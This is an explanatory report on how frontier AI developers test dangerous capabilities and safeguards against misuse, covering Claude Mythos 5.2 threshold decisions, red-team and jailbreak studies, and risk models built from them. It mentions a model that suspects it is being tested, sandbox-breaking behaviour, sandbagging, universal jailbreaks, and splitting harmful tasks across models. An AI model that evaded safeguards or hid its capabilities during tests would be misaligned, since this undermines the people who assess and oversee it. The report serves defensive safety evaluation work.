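Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 on November 9, 2026, and again concluded that its model had not reached CB-2. In another 16-hour exercise, no team's plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, according to system card extracts in Zvi Mowshowitz's blog review, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Anthropic also found that the model often overestimated how original its ideas were.

Other results moved closer to the threshold. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Teams also had trouble with the software and tools, which Anthropic did not necessarily attribute to the model's ability. Better tools might have produced better plans, so the low feasibility scores depend partly on elicitation.

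Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that three outside groups, including METR and the UK's AI Security Institute, tested the model before Anthropic released it. The model expressed suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model that it was being tested. Anthropic says this makes the model's behavior in real use harder to predict.

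### What the EU's code of practice requires

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, commits the companies that sign it to using elicitation and safety margins. They must evaluate models with at least state-of-the-art elicitation, using techniques that reduce the risk of both weak elicitation and sandbagging. The code's examples include fine-tuning, better prompts and harnesses, and more computing power during the test. Signatories must at least match what realistic misusers could get out of the model, and test it with tools like those it will have once deployed.

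Signatories to the code can judge whether a risk is acceptable by defining tiers based on the model's capabilities. They must include at least one tier that the model hasn't reached. They must also apply a safety margin that allows for weak elicitation, later improvements in capability and safeguards that fail. The code doesn't give a number for the margin, so each company has to choose and justify its own.

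Anthropic says its compliance framework is meant to satisfy the code, among other sets of rules. The elicitation standard is demanding for a threshold like CB-2, which concerns well-resourced teams. In an automated test of RNA sequence design, Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 two hours of tool use and a million tokens. A well-resourced team could use far more. A higher budget may make less difference in RNA design than it did in AISI's hacking tests, but Anthropic could check this by publishing scores at several budgets.

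### Do the published tests support the conclusions?

Critics of these decisions often accept the conclusion but object to the reasoning. Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 does not reach CB-2, but asks what result would have led Anthropic to decide otherwise. He makes the same complaint about the cyber threshold. In an earlier review, *Claude Opus 4.6*, he supported that model's release while arguing that the process behind the decision was breaking down.

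The objection is serious because a developer that doesn't say in advance which result would count as reaching the threshold can explain away each improvement by pointing to whatever the model still does badly. gentic.news argues that measurement gaps bias decisions toward "not crossed", and suggests intermediate warning levels that would apply before a model reaches the main threshold.

The thresholds have also changed. CB-2 used to concern help for moderately resourced teams backed by experts, according to *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* from ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' documents. Under the newer definition, a model must be able to replace world-leading specialists. Anthropic calls this a clarification. The new wording is easier to test, but a model could give a moderately resourced team a lot of help without replacing a world-leading specialist.

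Mowshowitz disputes one negative finding outright. Anthropic's threshold for AI research includes doubling the pace of its own progress, and the Mythos 5.2 card concluded that the model had not done so. He cites an estimated speedup of 1.88 times, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.62 to 2.28. The interval includes 2, so this estimate alone doesn't rule out a doubling.

The day after the release, Anthropic updated its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, to say that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. This partly reconciles the two documents. But the policy applies when Anthropic observes *or expects* such an acceleration, so a test of the current model could not have settled the question alone.

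Developers have reasonable replies to some of these criticisms. Goemans and colleagues chose a qualitative standard for acceptable risk because they think a numerical one would suggest more precision than current methods allow. They also argue that an imperfect written argument is better than an unstated one, since outsiders can see which step they disagree with. Critics could question Anthropic's finding on Mythos 5.1 in detail only because the company had published the ratings and the weaknesses behind it.

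Anthropic's strongest reply is that its releases don't depend entirely on the CB-2 finding. It restricted access to advanced biology capabilities in Mythos 5.1 even though it had concluded the model was below the threshold. If that conclusion is wrong, the restrictions may still prevent harm, provided they work.

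## Can behavioral tests show that safeguards against misuse are adequate?

Once a model has a dangerous capability, its developer can no longer use an inability argument. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, the developer needs a safety case based on safeguards against misuse. These include refusal training, software that blocks harmful requests and answers, and bans for suspicious users.

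No set of safeguards stops every attacker, so the developer has to show that getting past them takes more time, money and skill than the relevant attackers have. This is another claim of absence, namely that no method within those attackers' resources gets the dangerous help out of the protected system. Testers can disprove it by finding such a method, but as with capability tests, failing to find one can't prove it.

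### What tests can measure in each layer

| Layer | What a behavioral test can measure | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | How often the model complies with harmful requests | Requests in a form nobody tried |
| Input and output classifiers | How many harmful and harmless messages they block | Attacks unlike those in the test |
| Account monitoring and bans | How much misuse gets an account banned, and how long a replacement takes to get | Methods that would be illegal for testers to use |
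| Response to discovered failures | How quickly the developer fixes a reported failure, and whether the fix works | Failures that nobody reports |

The simplest test of refusals is to send a model a fixed set of harmful requests and count the harmful answers. A model that refused everything would get a perfect score, so Scale AI's *Fortress*, a benchmark of more than 1,000 adversarial prompts, pairs each one with a harmless prompt and also counts unnecessary refusals.

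Safeguards that rarely fail may still give an attacker a good chance of success over several attempts. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports the chance that a single attempt gets past a model's safeguards. For chemical weapons, the figures in November 2026 were 5.7 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made ten would have a 44 percent chance of succeeding at least once with Neon and a 13 percent chance with Astra. An attacker who learns from each failure might do better, but one harmful answer may not be enough to complete a weapon.

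Developers combine layers of safeguards because any one of them can fail. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that the company uses several to reduce its reliance on any single safeguard. But one attack may defeat several layers, just as separate versions of the program in the software experiment described earlier often failed together. Developers therefore have to test the layers together as well as separately.

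Outside testers with only the public API can't fully test the safeguards. They can see that an attack failed, but often not which layer stopped it or whether another layer would have caught it. They also may not know whether the system has flagged their account. Without a helpful-only version of the model, they can't easily check how much worse an answer is than the one an unprotected model would have given.

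### From red-team effort to an estimate of risk

The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends that developers start by stating what their safeguards must prevent, which attackers they are considering and what they assume. They should then describe the safeguards they plan to use, gather evidence that these work, and plan regular reassessments. Finally, they should decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient. It also recommends that third parties either gather the evidence or review it.

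These steps don't establish how much protection is enough. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) builds on them by using red-team results to estimate risk. Its example concerns people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 who each spend more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm.

Experts write a set of requests that someone trying to misuse the model would need to make. A red team then tries to get useful answers from the protected model, in any order and with any wording. Graders score each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the unprotected model gives. Each red-team member's results form a curve showing how many requests they fulfilled after a given amount of time spent evading safeguards.

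Bans would interrupt the red team's work, so the developer tests them separately. It tells red-team members when it would have banned them and adds time to their totals. A second red team measures how long it takes to get around a ban, and experts adjust for illegal methods that the team can't use.

A red-team test can overstate what attackers could achieve when a developer regularly updates its safeguards. Clymer and colleagues imagine a developer that does so every 24 hours. A red-team member who found a universal jailbreak, a method that works on every request, could use it on the whole set of requests before the next update. A real attacker might need only a few answers a day and lose the method before getting the rest. Their test therefore also updates the safeguards after every three fulfilled requests.

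The developer next puts the evasion times into an uplift model, which estimates how much harm the AI adds. Let *a* be the number of attempts per year, *D* the expected damage from each success, and *p(t)* the chance of success for someone who spends time *t*. The yearly risk is:

R = a × D × (average of p(t) over the times people are willing to spend)

The uplift is R with the protected model minus R with no model. To find p(t) for the protected model, the developer starts with the unprotected one and adds the time that evasion takes:

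p_protected(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unprotected(r/Q)

Here *r* is the number of requests, *Q* is the number of requests a person would make per day without safeguards, and *E(r)* is the total time needed to evade safeguards for *r* requests. Someone who would have reached a given chance of success after 20 days without safeguards needs 20 days plus *E(r)* with them. If they aren't willing to spend that long, they give up with a lower chance of success.

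### An illustrative calculation

As an invented example, suppose 100 novices a year attempt an attack. Seventy give up after one month, 20 after three months and 10 after six months, for a total of 190 months of work. Each month of work adds 0.01 percentage points to a person's chance of success if they work without the model, and 0.1 points if they use an unprotected model. The developer will accept at most 0.05 additional expected successes per year from the model.

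| Situation | Expected successes per year | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| No model | 0.019 | none |
| Unprotected model | 0.190 | 0.171 |
| Each day of useful help takes four more days of evasion | 0.038 | 0.019 |
| Each person needs one month to find a universal jailbreak | 0.097 | 0.078 |
| Someone posts a universal jailbreak that anyone can use at once | 0.190 | 0.171 |

The fourth row is calculated as if people who give up after one month do as well as they would have without the model. Only the safeguards in the third row meet the developer's limit, because they slow down every request. The safeguards in the fourth row delay an attacker only once, so people willing to spend three or six months still get most of the benefit. The developer therefore needs to know how much time the safeguards add as the number of requests grows, as well as how long the first success takes.

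The last row shows why the estimate has to stay current. If safeguards that normally work as in the third row fail completely for one month, the failure adds about 0.013 expected successes. A year-long failure adds about 0.15.

In Clymer and colleagues' example, a developer releases the model only if the estimated risk is below its limit, and keeps testing the safeguards afterwards. The red team can search social media and buy jailbreaks on black markets, as an attacker could. If the estimated risk is on course to exceed the limit, the developer has one month to improve the safeguards or restrict access. In one simulation with example numbers, the risk took three months to cross the limit after a universal jailbreak appeared, so one month was fast enough. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* says that a jailbreak bounty could also provide ongoing evidence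 about risk.

The safety case combines these steps into a claim that risk stays below the limit. That claim holds only if the model adds no serious risk by another route, any errors in the tests and uplift model overstate the risk, the developer responds in time, and the safeguards stay in place.

Many of these conditions depend on expert judgment. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some of the uplift model's assumptions are false, though they think developers can make all of them conservative. For example, the model treats attempts as independent, but one attacker can share a jailbreak with another. It also assumes that people make the same requests in the same order with or without safeguards, but safeguards might lead them to look for easier requests.

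The argument works best for attacks that take weeks and many requests. Clymer and colleagues say the argument is hard to make when a few requests could cause serious harm, because the damage might occur before the developer could respond. Their limit on risk is also only as reliable as the estimates of how many people will attempt an attack and how long they will persist, and there may be little data to base those estimates on.

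### What red-team hours and bounties are worth

If a red team works for 3,000 hours without success, and successes occur at a constant rate, the zero-success bound described earlier excludes rates above about one per 1,000 hours. But 10,000 users who each spent an hour on similar attempts could still expect up to ten successes in total, and one of those users might share the method.

The hours spent red-teaming also reflect only the skill of the people who did it. Clymer and colleagues want red-team members to be better at evading safeguards than the novices they stand in for, so that the team's results limit what novices could be expected to achieve, an argument called human-bounding. The developer pays red-team members bonuses for success, and they own no shares in the company because a failed test could delay a profitable release. Contractors who do much worse than the others leave the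 team.

In *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), Timm, Struppek and colleagues at FAR.AI measured how much an attacker's expertise matters. In July 2026, they tested four models with 1,000 random combinations of publicly available attack methods and 500 expert-guided ones. They counted an attack as universal if it worked on more than 75 percent of harmful requests in at least one of five areas (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats).

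| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random attacks | In 500 expert-guided attacks | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

For Grok, 6 percent of random attacks were universal, compared with 77 percent of expert-guided ones. The successes show that Grok's and Gemini's safeguards took little effort to evade. Finding no universal jailbreak is less informative. The methods can form more than 100 million combinations. If the 1,000 attacks were a simple random sample of these, a result of zero would be compatible with a success rate of up to 0.3 percent, or about 300,000 working combinations.

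*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, gives the $14,000 figure and says it does not certify that the two models are safe. The figure is a statistical lower bound on the cost of this kind of search, so the true cost may be far higher. But it is less than the $30,000 that Clymer and colleagues' novice might have, so this result alone wouldn't show that a jailbreak is beyond the novice's budget, even if dollars spent on random search were the right measure.

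Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, but they also left out attacks that adapt to a model's answers, which may explain why other testers got different results. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking the final version.

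GPT-5.6 shows a similar contrast. Citing OpenAI's system card, the security vendor Penligent reports that AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before release, some within hours. OpenAI fixed the specific attacks, but AISI expected more red-teaming to find similar ones. Timm and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol after its release, so the fixes might explain some of the difference. Even so, the zeros in their table don't show that a skilled team would fail.

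Safeguards have improved. Computer Weekly reports that the time AISI's red team needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours over multiple generations of models. Several hours is still far less than the two weeks or more that Clymer and colleagues' novices spend on an attempt, though AISI's experts are probably much more skilled.

Evidence from human red-teaming can also become outdated even if the model doesn't change. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated method for generating universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. A developer whose safety case relied on how long people take to find a universal jailbreak would have had to retest its safeguards.

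Bounties can bring in more testers and continue after release, when new attacks appear. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and AISI have said bounty programs could help keep safeguards effective, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*. But an unclaimed reward is weak evidence that safeguards are adequate unless many capable people tried for it. The reward may be too small, or someone who finds a jailbreak may prefer to use or sell it.

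Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI's models misbehave and earn a reward* (2026) reports that OpenAI's public safety bounty excludes jailbreaks. OpenAI handles some of them, including those that produce dangerous biological information, in private campaigns that researchers apply to join. A lack of jailbreak reports in the public program is therefore no evidence of how hard the model is to jailbreak.

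Finding a failure helps only if the developer fixes it. Gleave writes in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that developers listen to reports from FAR.AI, which he leads, but dispute how serious the failures are, set their own timetables and don't guarantee a fix. If a developer promises in its safety case to respond within a month, the safety case needs records showing that the developer usually does so.

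Even a successful jailbreak doesn't show how much harm a person could do. Vaccaro and colleagues object that red-teaming usually stops once harmful text appears, without checking whether someone could use it or could have managed with a search engine. They recommend comparing people working alone, the model working alone, and people working with the model. A developer could use such a trial to estimate the success rates in the uplift model, instead of relying only on experts' guesses.

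### Results with and without safeguards

A developer can't infer how much harm would follow a safeguard failure from a refusal rate, or how likely that failure is from a capability score. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* that companies should therefore publish results both with and without safeguards.

They illustrated this with four models from 2024. They had no access to unprotected versions, so they estimated capability with WMDP's chemistry questions, which the protected models almost never refused to answer. To measure compliance, they had GPT-4o turn those questions into open-ended requests and kept the 39 that a safety classifier labeled unsafe. An automated grader then judged whether each model complied.

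| Model | Accuracy on chemistry questions | Compliance with unsafe requests |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 70–75% | 10–15% |
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 10–15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 10–15% |

Assessing risk requires both capability scores and compliance rates, because o1 scores about as high as GPT-4o but complies about as often as Gemini. Bowen and colleagues suppose, for illustration, that accuracy above 60 percent is unacceptable without protection. GPT-4o would then need stronger safeguards before any release. A protected version of o1 might be acceptable through an API, but its developer would have to guard the weights and prevent harmful fine-tuning. If the limit were 80 percent, all four models might be acceptable, but GPT-4o's compliance would still be a reason for concern about its successors.

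Bowen and colleagues suggest that, under the 60 percent limit, Claude and Gemini might be safe even with published weights. A multiple-choice test of protected models is limited support for this, because it gives only a lower bound on capability. The compliance figures are also rough, since a rate of 50 percent on 39 requests has a margin of error of about 16 points. The requests were direct, so the test shows how the models responded to an unsophisticated user, not how well they resisted attack. Bowen and colleagues call the figures illustrative and recommend a separate test of how easily attackers can get past the safeguards.

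Bowen and colleagues want test results both with and without safeguards, so that developers can find weak safeguards before a more capable model depends on them. One objection is that a safety case needs only one convincing argument, so a developer whose unprotected model is harmless doesn't need to prove that it refuses harmful requests. Bowen and colleagues accept that this may be enough for releasing the current model. Their review found that companies rarely reported both results. OpenAI did so for o1, while Google published only results with safeguards for Gemini 1.5.

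### Where the claim stops

Tests of a protected API provide evidence only about misuse by people who have to use that API. Anyone who steals the weights or downloads published ones can avoid the safeguards, so the relevant evidence for these people is how the model performs after fine-tuning and other tampering. AISI's principles leave protection against theft to separate security measures.

Fine-tuning through an API can also weaken safeguards, even when the weights stay secret. Bowen and colleagues cite research in which attackers easily got around companies' checks on training data. They point out that Google let customers fine-tune two Gemini 1.5 models without restricting the data, although its published tests covered only the versions with safeguards in place. A developer that offers fine-tuning has to test what customers can make the model do after fine-tuning it, under the same checks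 and monitoring that customers will face.

An attacker may not need a harmful answer if they can split a dangerous project into requests that each look harmless and send some to a different model. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs* (Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 demonstration that a frontier model and an open one could together complete malicious tasks that neither could do alone. A test that grades each answer separately would miss this. Account monitoring might detect a suspicious series of requests, but not the work done on another company's model. Kaunismaa and colleagues also found that the harmless outputs of a well-protected model can help train other models to be more dangerous.

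The risk a developer should attribute to its model also depends on other models. Timm and colleagues warn that an attacker who fails with one model can look for another with weaker safeguards. In the uplift model, a capable, poorly protected competitor raises the risk that exists without the developer's model, so the same safeguards appear to leave less uplift. That may accurately estimate the difference one release makes. But if every developer used the others' weak safeguards to justify its own, each could report a small uplift while attackers could still get plenty of help.
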